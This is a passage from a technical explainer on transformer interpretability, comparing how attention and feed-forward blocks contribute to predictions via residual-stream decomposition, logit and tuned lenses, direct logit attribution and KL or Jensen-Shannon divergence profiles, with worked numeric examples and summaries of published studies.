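Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) applied the same formula to whole vectors in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They split each vector that BERT produces into four terms: the original input, everything the attention blocks added, everything the feed-forward blocks added, and the accumulated biases. The bias term includes both fixed offsets in the model's weights and the shifts that normalization makes. BERT normalizes after each addition, so they rescaled every addition by all the normalizations that came after it. The sum of the four terms then matched the actual vector to within about one part in ten million.

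They defined the importance of a term t in a vector e as t·e/‖e‖². This is the signed share with the full vector as its target, so the values for the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms sum to one. They ran BERT on 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The input dominated at first but fell to 0.045 by the last layer. The feed-forward term was at least 0.4 in most layers, while attention averaged no more than 0.3 in any layer. The biases made up as much as 23% of the final vector, although they contain little information about the text.

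Part of the feed-forward lead may come from the architecture. The feed-forward block comes last in each layer, so its additions pass through fewer normalizations than attention's, which probably affects their size. The feed-forward term also includes any effect attention had by changing a feed-forward block's input.

Mickus and colleagues then tested how well each term alone could recover hidden words (the task BERT is trained on), distinguish different senses of a word, and label named entities such as people and places. For table entries marked "trained", they fitted a new classifier to the term.

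| Task | Attention term alone | Feed-forward term alone | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words, BERT's own output matrix (accuracy) | 39.6% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Hidden words, trained classifier (accuracy) | 49.3% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Word senses, trained classifier (accuracy) | 66.7% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| Named entities, trained classifier (F1 score) | 32.9% | 30.8% | 32.3% |

With a trained classifier, the feed-forward term was better for predicting hidden words and the attention term was better for identifying word senses. Leaving out the feed-forward term slightly improved word-sense accuracy, from 66.0% to 66.7%. The gap on named entities is less reliable because scores varied by a percentage point or more between training runs. The term with the larger geometric importance was therefore not the more useful one for every task, which is a reason to be wary of calling one block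 dominant without specifying the task.

### Proximity to the sum

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed using distance instead of norm alone. They argued that, because of anisotropy, a measure must account for a vector's orientation as well as its norm. Their measure assigns a larger contribution to a component the closer it is to the sum that includes it.

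*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) adopts this idea to trace which parts of a model contribute to a prediction. It defines the proximity of a component z to a sum y as ‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, with negative values replaced by zero. The subscript 1 marks a different measure of length, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so (−3, 1) has length 4. A component's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all components.

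Because y − z is the sum of everything except z, proximity is how much the sum would shrink, measured in this norm, if we left z out. A component that makes the sum shorter has a proximity of zero.

For the feed-forward block, the sum h + a + m has two components, m and the existing stream, h + a. In the running example, this block changes the stream from (7, 0) to (4, 1), reducing its length from 7 to 5. The feed-forward block gets an importance of 0 and the existing stream gets 1. At the attention step, where the sum is h + a, attention gets an importance of 3/7, or 0.43, if we treat the whole attention block as one component.

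| Measure, for h = (4, 0), a = (3, 0), m = (−3, 1) | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Norm share | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Cosine with the stream | 1 | −0.95 |
| Signed share | 0 | 1 |
| Importance by proximity | 0.43 | 0 |

Signed share and proximity lead to opposite conclusions for the same three vectors. The feed-forward block has a high signed share because it determined the layer's net change, but its proximity is zero because it mostly removed information. Signed share seems the better measure of which block dominates a layer, since a block that erases information still changes the output. Proximity suits Ferrando and Voita's question of where a vector's content came from.

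Proximity also gives short additions disproportionately low importance. If the entries of the stream and the addition behave like independent random numbers, an addition with a norm ratio of 0.3 has an importance of about 0.06, and one with a ratio of 0.1 has an importance of about 0.005.

Comparing the two blocks by this measure takes some care, because Ferrando and Voita split attention into one component for each head and each position it draws on but leave the feed-forward block whole. They note that feed-forward blocks therefore generally score higher than individual heads, and suggest using different thresholds for the two. Adding the heads' scores together doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rule about negative values applies to each component separately. If a = (3, 0) is the sum of (6, 0) from one head and (−3, 0) from another, attention's importance rises from 0.43 to 0.6,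 although the block's output has not changed.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, feed-forward importance in Llama 2-7B was highest in the early layers, then declined until the last layer, where it was high again. Other researchers found similar late surges in norm ratios and norm shares. At the first full stop in a text, nearly every block had an importance close to zero in most layers, and that position functioned for later tokens much like the marker that opens a text. On addition and subtraction problems, feed-forward importance fell to zero in some layers. Those blocks may have been adding very little or erasing, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two.

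The measure needs only one run of the model, which makes it about 100 times faster than an automated search that replaces activations one at a time. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built it into *LM Transparency Tool*, a free program that displays the important attention connections and feed-forward blocks behind each prediction.

### Whether later computation uses the direction

All of these measures, and any geometric refinements of them, depend only on h, a and m. Changing the weights of every later layer would therefore leave this layer's measures unchanged, even though it could completely change how the layer's additions affect the output.

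In the running example, the layer turns (4, 0) into (4, 1). Suppose a later block uses only the first entry of the stream. Ignoring normalization, the layer makes no difference to that block, even though its two additions each have length 3 or more. For a block that uses only the second entry, only the feed-forward addition matters.

BERT's feed-forward term shows the same dependence in a real model. BERT's own output matrix recovered 1.4% of hidden words from that term, while a newly trained classifier recovered 53.8% from the same vectors. The vectors contained the information, but BERT's own matrix could use it only in combination with the other terms. Adding just the biases, which recovered 4.4% on their own, raised the feed-forward score to 48.8%.

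*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) subtracts the feed-forward output m from the residual stream and records which features change. It identifies features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a residual vector into features, and uses the cosine between feature directions as a baseline. The subtraction shows how the feed-forward block changed the features at that layer, but because it happens after the layer has run, it does not show whether any later layer uses them.

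To test how much later layers depend on each layer's output, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, although it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The positive cosines in that half show that the additions reinforce the residual stream, but the skipping experiment was needed to show that they mostly affect the prediction rather than further computation.

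## Reading a prediction from inside the network

To see which next tokens an addition favours, researchers convert residual vectors from inside the network into next-token probabilities. The simplest way to do this is the logit lens:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm_final is the model's last normalization. The formula needs no training and treats h as if it were the last layer's output.

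The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The readings from the earliest layers were nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Later layers gave better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the end of the network. One test text repeated a phrase that had earlier ended in "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. As nostalgebraist cautions, the lens picks up only some of the information in a vector.

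The logit lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions in use from layer to layer, though this isn't guaranteed. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its predictions would be exactly the same, but the logit lens would return nonsense for every layer in between.

Small differences in the formula also matter. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the logit lens without the final normalization. Doubling the length of a vector then doubles every logit and makes the prediction more confident, so predictions can seem to become more certain only because the stream's vectors grow longer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that made the opposite mistake, normalizing twice at the last layer. The new version checks that the lens reproduces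 the model's output there, which is an easy test for anyone using the method.

### Why early layers are hard to read

The model's output is W_U · Norm_final(h + all later additions). The logit lens sets the later additions to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that this choice is arbitrary, because later layers may add vectors whose average is far from zero. The model can come to depend on that average as a constant offset, which the logit lens omits.

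The meaning of a direction also changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of residual vectors vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI, and found that these patterns became less similar as the layers got farther apart. A few entries with very high variance, which appear at some layers and not others, add to the difference.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, another EleutherAI model, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token.

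The lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, gave 0.0068 bits.

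This affects any comparison of attention and feed-forward blocks, because a block that mainly moves the vector into the final layer's coordinates may change the reading a lot without changing the information the model has about the next token.

### Training a correction

The tuned lens applies a learned matrix A and a learned vector b before the logit lens, with a separate pair for each layer:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(Ah + b))

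The vector b can substitute for the average of the later additions, and A can convert one layer's directions into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues start with a correction that changes nothing, then train A and b for 250 steps to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction, keeping the model's own weights fixed. At the width of gpt-oss-120b, A would have about 8.3 million entries, compared with 579 million in a newly trained unembedding.

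Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Tuned-lens predictions had lower perplexity than logit-lens predictions at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and they were much less biased in GPT-Neo-2.7B. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, with only a modest loss.

That last result is useful for comparing blocks. The published method trains corrections for the vectors between layers, so the halfway vector h + a has no correction of its own. If a researcher used one correction before a block and another after it, the difference between the two readings would partly come from the corrections. Using the same correction for h, h + a and h + a + m avoids this, though the fit is slightly worse.

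A trained correction can also supply information that the layer has not yet used. The vector b could learn how common each token is, so even an input vector with no useful content would produce a plausible guess such as "the". The matrix A could learn to turn the vector for "New" into a high score for "York", even if the model itself doesn't make that connection until ten layers later.

Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by training the lens to match the model's final prediction instead of the true next token, so the lens isn't rewarded for predicting better than the model does. The lens can still compute from an early layer's vector what the model computes only in later layers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) deliberately trains a tuned lens on the true probabilities to test whether the vector contains the information, and warns that such a lens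 may surface mechanisms the model does not use.

To check their lens, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced its readings and removed them from the model's vectors. These directions also tended to disproportionately influence the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens generally relies on features the model uses, though it doesn't validate every reading. The untrained logit lens needs similar checks. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a successful logit-lens reading as evidence of what a vector represents, and uses separate interventions to test whether later computation depends on it.

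### Newer lenses

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tries a "coda lens" on Huginn, a model that passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The lens runs the intermediate vector through the model's last two transformer layers before applying the unembedding. This replaces the trained correction with computation the model already performs. But those two layers may also work out part of the answer, so the resulting prediction may not reflect the intermediate vector alone.

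The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates how later layers would transform a vector h. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in one vector on another. For each layer, the method computes the Jacobians from h to the final vectors at the same and later positions, then averages them over positions and prompts into a single matrix J. The reading is softmax(W_U · Norm(Jh)).

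Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that J is exactly the slope of the best linear fit from h to the average final vector if the residual vectors are Gaussian. Real residual vectors are not Gaussian, and later layers are not linear. The resulting errors in Qwen3-8B were largest in the early layers, so this lens does not solve the early-layer problem either. Yan and colleagues improved its readings by averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects.

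The Jacobian lens measures something different from the tuned lens because its average includes later positions. A block could substantially change the Jacobian lens reading by adding a concept that appears in the output two sentences later, without changing the next token.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) addresses another weakness, that middle layers often give the same generic words for very different prompts. For both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the logit lens on Microsoft's Phi-2 gave words such as "not" and "more". When Tuomi subtracted one prompt's residual vector from the other's and applied the unembedding to the difference, food words such as "crispy" and "delicious" appeared from layer 8 onwards. The same subtraction works separately on attention and feed-forward additions.

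The result is a list of score differences, not a probability distribution, so it can't be used directly in a KL divergence. The top-ranked words are also unreliable. Across five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten words for the same contrast had an overlap of 0.08.

### Reading the stream or reading the addition

A lens can be used on a block in two ways. A cumulative reading applies it to the whole stream before and after the block, and an isolated reading applies it only to what the block adds. The two readings can be very different.

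Take the earlier example, with h = (4, 0), a = (3, 0) and m = (−3, 1). Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, the first entry of the normalized vector is the logit for "Paris", and the second is the logit for "London". Using RMSNorm without a learned scale, the logit lens gives:

| Vector | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| h | 0.80 |
| h + a | 0.80 |
| h + a + m | 0.74 |
| a alone | 0.80 |
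| m alone | 0.14 |

In the cumulative readings, attention changes nothing and the feed-forward block makes "Paris" slightly less likely. In the isolated readings, attention seems to predict "Paris" and the feed-forward block seems to predict "London" with some confidence. However, "Paris" is still well ahead after both additions.

Isolated readings exaggerate the effect of an addition because normalization removes its length. If a were (0.003, 0), its isolated reading would still be 0.80. An isolated reading shows which tokens the addition's direction favours, but not how much the addition affects the stream. Step KL, the divergence between the predictions just before and just after a block, therefore uses cumulative readings.

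### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution keeps the length of each addition. It projects the addition through the unembedding, but divides by the root mean square of the vector that actually left the last layer, h_final. For a model with RMSNorm, attention's contribution to the logit of token v is:

W_U[v] · (γ ⊙ a) / rms(h_final)

W_U[v] is the unembedding row for v, γ is the learned scale of the final normalization, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For the feed-forward contribution, m replaces a. Every vector in the stream has the same divisor, so the contributions of the original token vector and all the additions sum exactly to the final logit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces the method to Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream.

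If the example describes the last layer, h_final is (4, 1) and the divisor is about 2.92. The contributions are then:

| Vector | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|
| h | +1.37 | 0 |
| a | +1.03 | 0 |
| m | −1.03 | +0.34 |
| Final logit | 1.37 | 0.34 |

Attention's attribution for "Paris" is +1.03, even though the cumulative reading did not change when attention added a. The attribution is more informative here because without a, and with m unchanged, the stream would have ended at (1, 1) and the two tokens would have tied.

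The contributions do not exactly predict the effect of removing a block, because removing its addition also changes the divisor. They also leave out indirect effects, such as when an attention block's addition changes what a later feed-forward block adds.

A block's contribution to a single token's logit can also be misleading. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a block that raises every logit by 5 adds 5 to the correct answer's logit without making that answer more likely. Comparing the block's contributions to two competing tokens avoids this problem.

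### What attribution finds in recent work

Rana used direct logit attribution to study why models use words they have been told to avoid. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and an instruction not to use that word. For questions where the model strongly favoured the word without the instruction, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed +9.7 logits to the forbidden word when the model obeyed and +12.4 when it disobeyed. Attention contributed −1.2 and −0.8 respectively.

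The feed-forward block therefore dominates this layer by direct contribution and accounts for most of the difference between obeying and disobeying. Some of the change from 9.7 to 12.4 could be a response to attention's output, but the attribution assigns all of it to the feed-forward block.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing logit through three models. They report the feed-forward share at the layer where each model's integration of visual information peaks:

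| Model | Peak layer | Feed-forward share |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24 | 82.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 14 | 47.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27 | 68.2% |

Mann and colleagues describe these as shares of the growth in the margin and conclude that feed-forward blocks contribute most of it. Even by their own figures, though, attention contributes slightly more in PaliGemma-3B.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The method section and the table's caption describe them as shares of the update to the residual stream, based on relative magnitudes. That would make them closer to norm shares than to direct logit attribution. A share of margin growth would also need a rule for contributions with opposite signs. In Rana's obedient cases, for example, feed-forward blocks contribute +9.7 and attention contributes −1.2, so the feed-forward share is 114% of the net change but 89% of the sum of the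 absolute values.

In a second breakdown for LLaVA, attention dominates layers 21 to 28, with a share of 72%. These include layer 24, where the feed-forward share is supposedly 82.1%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless layer 24 is an exception, so the 47.6–82.1% range is weak evidence about which block raises the correct answer's score.

Small models allow a cleaner test. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic, mostly without normalization, so the contributions add up without having to hold a normalization divisor fixed. On the task of adding 7 to a three-digit number, attention supplied about 40% of the correct digit's logit in models with an ordinary feed-forward block, and about 60% in models that split the block into four experts and used one per token. Both kinds of model had nearly the same total number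 of parameters, but each token in the expert models had access to only a quarter of the feed-forward capacity.

For the tens digit in the ordinary models, the feed-forward block supplied about 60% of the correct digit's logit. Yet swapping in its output from a different problem changed the predicted digit only about 10% of the time, compared with about 50% for attention. Smithline and Mascioli explain that attention carried the information that distinguished between competing digits.

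On modular addition, the feed-forward block supplied 88–99% of the correct answer's logit across the tested designs. The model had to give its answer at the equals sign, but the two numbers were at earlier positions, and only attention could carry them forward. The feed-forward block's large direct contribution therefore depended on information that attention had moved.

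## Measuring how far each block moves the prediction with KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence condenses two lens readings into one number for how different they are. For distributions p and q over the same vocabulary, the formula is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v and gives the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by each token's probability under p. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

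To compare the two blocks in a layer, a researcher runs the model once and applies the same lens to the stream at three points:

- p0 is the reading from h, before attention;
- p1 is the reading from h + a, between the blocks;
- p2 is the reading from h + a + m, after the feed-forward block.

Attention's step KL is KL(p1‖p0), and the feed-forward block's is KL(p2‖p1). Eliasof recorded the stream at the same three points but compared its geometry rather than its predictions.

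Reading the stream before and after a block predates step KL. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) did this for feed-forward blocks and found that projecting m alone onto the vocabulary did not give an interpretable result.

KL divergence depends on the order of p and q. With the newer distribution first, a step KL is largest when a block makes a very unlikely token likely. With the older distribution first, it is largest when a block nearly rules out a token that was likely. Step KLs from two studies are comparable only if both used the same order.

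### Steps that don't add up

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the readings are p0 = (0.5, 0.5), p1 = (0.9, 0.1) and p2 = (0.5, 0.5). Attention makes the first token much more likely, and the feed-forward block exactly undoes the change. The step KLs are:

- attention: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats;
- feed-forward: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

The steps sum to 0.88, but the layer's net change, KL(p2‖p0), is zero. If we converted the steps to shares, the feed-forward block would get 58%, even though there is no net change to divide. Its step is also nearly 40% larger than attention's, but only because KL divergence is asymmetric, since the two blocks moved the prediction between the same two points in opposite directions.

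The step KLs can also sum to less than the KL for the net change. If the reading goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.9, 0.1), the step KLs are 0.08 and 0.12, while the KL from start to end is 0.37. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change. If a small change is split into ten equal steps in one direction, each step's KL is therefore about a hundredth of the KL for the whole change, and the ten together sum to about a tenth. Adding up step KLs over a whole model will undervalue blocks that make their changes gradually.

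A step KL also doesn't show whether the prediction improved. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) compared the output of GPT-2 Small with and without the feed-forward block in its last layer, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. No other block follows, so the KL divergence between the two outputs is effectively a step KL. It was 0.414 for the group of tokens where the block mattered most and 0.212 for the group at the other end of the paper's scale. But in the first group, the block raised the correct token's probability by a factor of only 1.15 on average, and most of the change in probability was among other tokens.

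### Progress towards the final prediction

We can give each step a sign by measuring whether it brings the reading closer to the model's final prediction, p_final:

- attention's progress is KL(p_final‖p0) − KL(p_final‖p1);
- the feed-forward block's progress is KL(p_final‖p1) − KL(p_final‖p2).

In the two-token example, if the model's final prediction is (0.9, 0.1), attention's progress is +0.37 and the feed-forward block's is −0.37. If the final prediction is (0.5, 0.5), the values are −0.51 and +0.51. They sum to zero in both cases because the layer's net change is zero.

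Progress also adds up over the whole network. The reading after one layer is the reading before the next, so each intermediate divergence appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these terms cancel. The last reading is the final prediction, so its divergence is zero, and the total progress equals the divergence of the first reading. If the first reading is 8 nats from the final prediction, the progress of all the blocks sums to exactly 8 nats, and a researcher can state what share of it came from attention.

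This cancellation requires a single reading at each boundary between layers. If a researcher using a tuned lens applies one layer's correction to all three readings in that layer and then switches to the next layer's, the last reading of one layer won't match the first reading of the next. The total then includes small changes that no block caused. The logit lens avoids this problem but is less reliable in early layers.

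The formula for attention's progress simplifies to Σ p_final(v) · [log p1(v) − log p0(v)], which is the average increase in log-probability, weighted by the final prediction. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the same quantity for a single token, scoring each attention and feed-forward block by how much it raised the log-probability of the word the model was predicting.

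Yu and colleagues chose log-probability because plain probability understates the contribution of early layers. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% if the token starts out unlikely, but from 50% to 88% if it starts at even odds. The log-probability rises by 1.99 in the first case and by 0.57 in the second, so the log score reverses the imbalance in favor of unlikely tokens instead of removing it. They describe the log curve as close to a straight line, but its slope is 1 minus the token's current probability, so it is nearly straight only while the token is unlikely. A late block that turns a likely token into a nearly certain one therefore gets a low score.

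Progress also measures movement towards the final prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. The change in the log-probability of the true next token across a block measures how much the block reduces the model's error. A block that pushes the model towards a confident mistake makes positive progress but lowers this log-probability.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single token can greatly raise the average. Suppose a block raises a token's probability from one in a billion to 0.9 in a two-token vocabulary, giving a step KL of 18.3 nats. If the other 99 tokens in the text each have a step KL of 0.1, the average is 0.28, almost three times the typical value. Low-precision arithmetic can also round a tiny probability to zero, which makes the KL infinite. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits prevents this.

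The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence limits the effect of such outliers. It compares each distribution with their average, A = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖A) + ½ KL(q‖A)

For every token, A(v) is at least half of p(v), so the ratio p(v)/A(v) is at most 2. The same holds for q. Each logarithm in the formula is therefore at most ln 2, which gives the JS divergence a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For small changes, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence. In the text above, the 99 ordinary tokens would have JS divergences of about 0.025 and the outlier would have 0.53. The average would be 0.030, only a fifth above the typical value.

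The limit also makes large changes hard to tell apart. Raising a token's probability from one in a thousand to 0.9 gives a JS divergence of 0.52, and raising it from one in a billion to 0.9 gives 0.53. The corresponding KL divergences are 5.9 and 18.3.

Some researchers instead symmetrize KL by averaging its two directions, but this has no upper limit. For the two-token example, the measures give:

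| Measure, in nats | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step KL | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Symmetrized KL | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| JS divergence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Progress towards (0.9, 0.1) | +0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Progress towards (0.5, 0.5) | −0.51 | +0.51 | 0 |

Both symmetric measures correctly give the blocks equal values, but only the signed measure shows that the blocks cancel. To compare dominance within a layer, it makes sense to report the JS divergence for the amount of movement and progress for its direction.

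### Which block goes first

In an ordinary layer, attention runs first, so its step starts from h, while the feed-forward step starts from the prediction after attention. This order can make attention's measured effect larger. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.5, and each block adds 2 to its logit relative to the only other token. Ignoring normalization, attention raises the probability to 0.88, and the feed-forward block then raises it to 0.98. The log-probability rises by 0.57 for attention and 0.11 for the feed-forward block, although both changed the relative logit by the same amount.

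The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging each participant's contribution over every possible order. Two blocks have two possible orders, so the calculation needs one extra reading, from h + m. In the example, each block contributes 0.57 when it goes first and 0.11 when it goes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.34. The two values still sum to the layer's total.

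Scoring each block by how much the reading drops without that block's addition gives both blocks 0.11. The two scores sum to less than a third of the total reading, because either addition alone produces most of it. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that such leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

Averaging over both orders suits models with parallel blocks, such as GPT-J, because neither block goes first and m doesn't depend on a.

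In a sequential layer, m depends on a, so the extra reading is harder to justify. Suppose the running example, with h = (4, 0), a = (3, 0) and m = (−3, 1), is the last layer. Under the two-token lens from earlier, attention's progress in the actual order is zero and the feed-forward block's is 0.013 nats. In the reverse order, the halfway vector is h + m = (1, 1), which splits the prediction evenly between "Paris" and "London". The feed-forward block's progress becomes −0.103 nats and attention's becomes +0.117. Averaged over both orders, attention gets +0.058 and the feed-forward block gets −0.045, so attention appears to be the more useful block.

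This result depends on a vector that the model would never produce. If attention had added nothing, the feed-forward block would have received h and computed a different addition, m′. The reverse order penalizes the feed-forward block for cancelling attention's addition when that addition isn't present.

A researcher could instead run the feed-forward block on h to get its output m′, then use h + m′ for the extra reading. The average then describes the two blocks, not just the two recorded vectors, and attributes to attention part of any change it causes in the feed-forward output. For sequential models, the simplest option is to keep the actual order and state that the feed-forward step includes the block's response to attention.

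Averaging over every block in a model takes much more computation. With 72 additions there are 2⁷² possible subsets, or nearly 5 sextillion, so researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

### Profiles over the layers

Most published profiles take readings only between layers, so they give one value per layer for the combined effect of attention and feed-forward. They cannot show which block dominates, but they are still useful for finding the layers where the prediction changes.

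One kind of profile measures how far each layer's prediction is from the final one. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, again on ten maths problems, and computed the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Around the middle of the network, the divergence began to fall and the lens's five most likely tokens began to overlap more with the model's. The norm ratios also drop at this depth, and the additions start to reinforce the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues take these results, together with their layer-skipping experiment, as evidence that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction.

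The fall in divergence from one layer to the next equals the sum of the two blocks' progress, so most of the measured progress in this model happens in the second half. Blocks in the first half may still prepare information that the logit lens can't read. Belrose and colleagues also warn that the lens is biased towards certain tokens, so its successive readings can't be interpreted as a model updating its beliefs.

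Repeating a profile with a trained lens is a good way to check whether the result depends on the lens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens reach their final prediction later than common ones in five Pythia models. The finding held with both lenses, and the delay with tuned lenses was between 0.73 and 1.25 times the delay with the logit lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also used a tuned lens and describes a "guess-then-refine" process. On tasks with a fixed set of answer labels, early layers move the labels to the top of the ranking and later layers determine which label ranks first.

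*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) extended this analysis to protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In ESM2, a widely used family of these models, the KL divergence between the final prediction and the tuned-lens reading fell slowly with depth. Siji and colleagues take this to mean that later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. But in the larger versions, agreement on the top prediction rose most in the final layers, so those layers must still be changing it fairly often.

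Divergences for proteins and text are not directly comparable, because their range depends on vocabulary size. A completely certain prediction is ln N nats from a uniform distribution over N tokens. This is 3.0 nats for the 20 standard amino acids and 12.2 nats for the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b.

Comparing two language models has a similar problem, since each has its own final prediction. *Lngram* (2026) adds a memory component to a mixture-of-experts model and compares its profile with the original design's. The new model's reading is further from its final prediction at layer 1, but closer in most middle and later layers. The paper concludes that information relevant to the prediction appears earlier. This is reasonable, but a model with less confident final predictions could also have lower divergences throughout, so such comparisons should also report the entropy of the final predictions.

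### Divergence between neighbouring layers

The other common profile compares each layer's reading with the next layer's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the JS divergence between neighbouring layers of LLaVA-1.5, whose language component has 32 layers, as it described images. The divergence was high in the early layers, fell rapidly around layer 18 and then stayed near zero for most tokens. It jumped again in late layers for some tokens, especially informative ones such as "boy" and "standing".

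Wang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the individual tokens in these descriptions, which stayed near zero until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. The early readings therefore changed a lot without getting noticeably closer to the word the model would output. Wang and colleagues describe this stage as rapid evolution of knowledge, but it could also be a series of poor lens readings that differ from one layer to the next. The divergence alone can't distinguish between the two.

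The sharp rise also produces a visible divergence. If a token's probability goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in one layer, the JS divergence for that layer is at least 0.19, regardless of how the other probabilities change. The rise and the near-zero values therefore can't occur in the same layers, so the boundaries at layers 18 and 20 are approximate.

To test whether the quiet layers between the early stage and the late jumps matter, Wang and colleagues skipped them. The descriptions stayed close in meaning to the originals. When they skipped nearly everything from the end of the early stage to the last five layers, the descriptions lost most of their similarity to the originals and contained more errors. The longer skip also removed the late jumps, so we can't attribute the damage to the quiet layers alone. The result is still consistent with the arithmetic above, since many small steps in one direction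 can add up to a large change.

Late changes also appear in a text-only model. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) used symmetrized KL to compare neighbouring layers in a standard two-billion-parameter model and in a similar model with narrower middle layers. In the narrower model, the layers' predictions changed more gradually through the middle of the network, then rapidly in the final layers as probability concentrated on the correct token.

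### Profiles for separate blocks

Profiles that separate the two blocks are much rarer, and most use a measure other than step KL. The closest to the signed measure is from Yu and colleagues, who took 33 readings of the average log-probability of the next token over 1,000 sentences, one before the first layer and one after every block of a 16-layer model. The average rose throughout, steeply in the lower layers and slowly in the upper ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that all the attention and feed-forward blocks are useful. This holds only on average, because a block could lower the probability of the next token in many sentences and still have a positive mean effect. Some of the early rise may also come from the stream becoming easier to read.

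They then compared logits for the prompt "The capital of France is". Attention blocks in layers 12 to 15 produced most of the logit gap between "Paris" and "London", using information they moved from the position of "France". Feed-forward blocks in layers 11 to 13 produced much of the gap between "Paris" and "Bordeaux". Which block dominates in this example therefore depends on the competing word. A step KL would combine both comparisons, along with thousands of less relevant ones, into a single number.

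*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applied the logit lens before each attention block and each feed-forward block while models counted letters in words, but used the readings only to track the scores of a few answer tokens. The same readings would be enough to compute the step KL of both block types.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied models after researchers had changed one of their stored facts. It compared lens readings of each block's input and output. The original answer was consistently less likely in the outputs of feed-forward blocks than in their inputs, while some late attention blocks showed the reverse. But each output was read on its own, so a lower probability there doesn't mean that adding the output makes the answer less likely.

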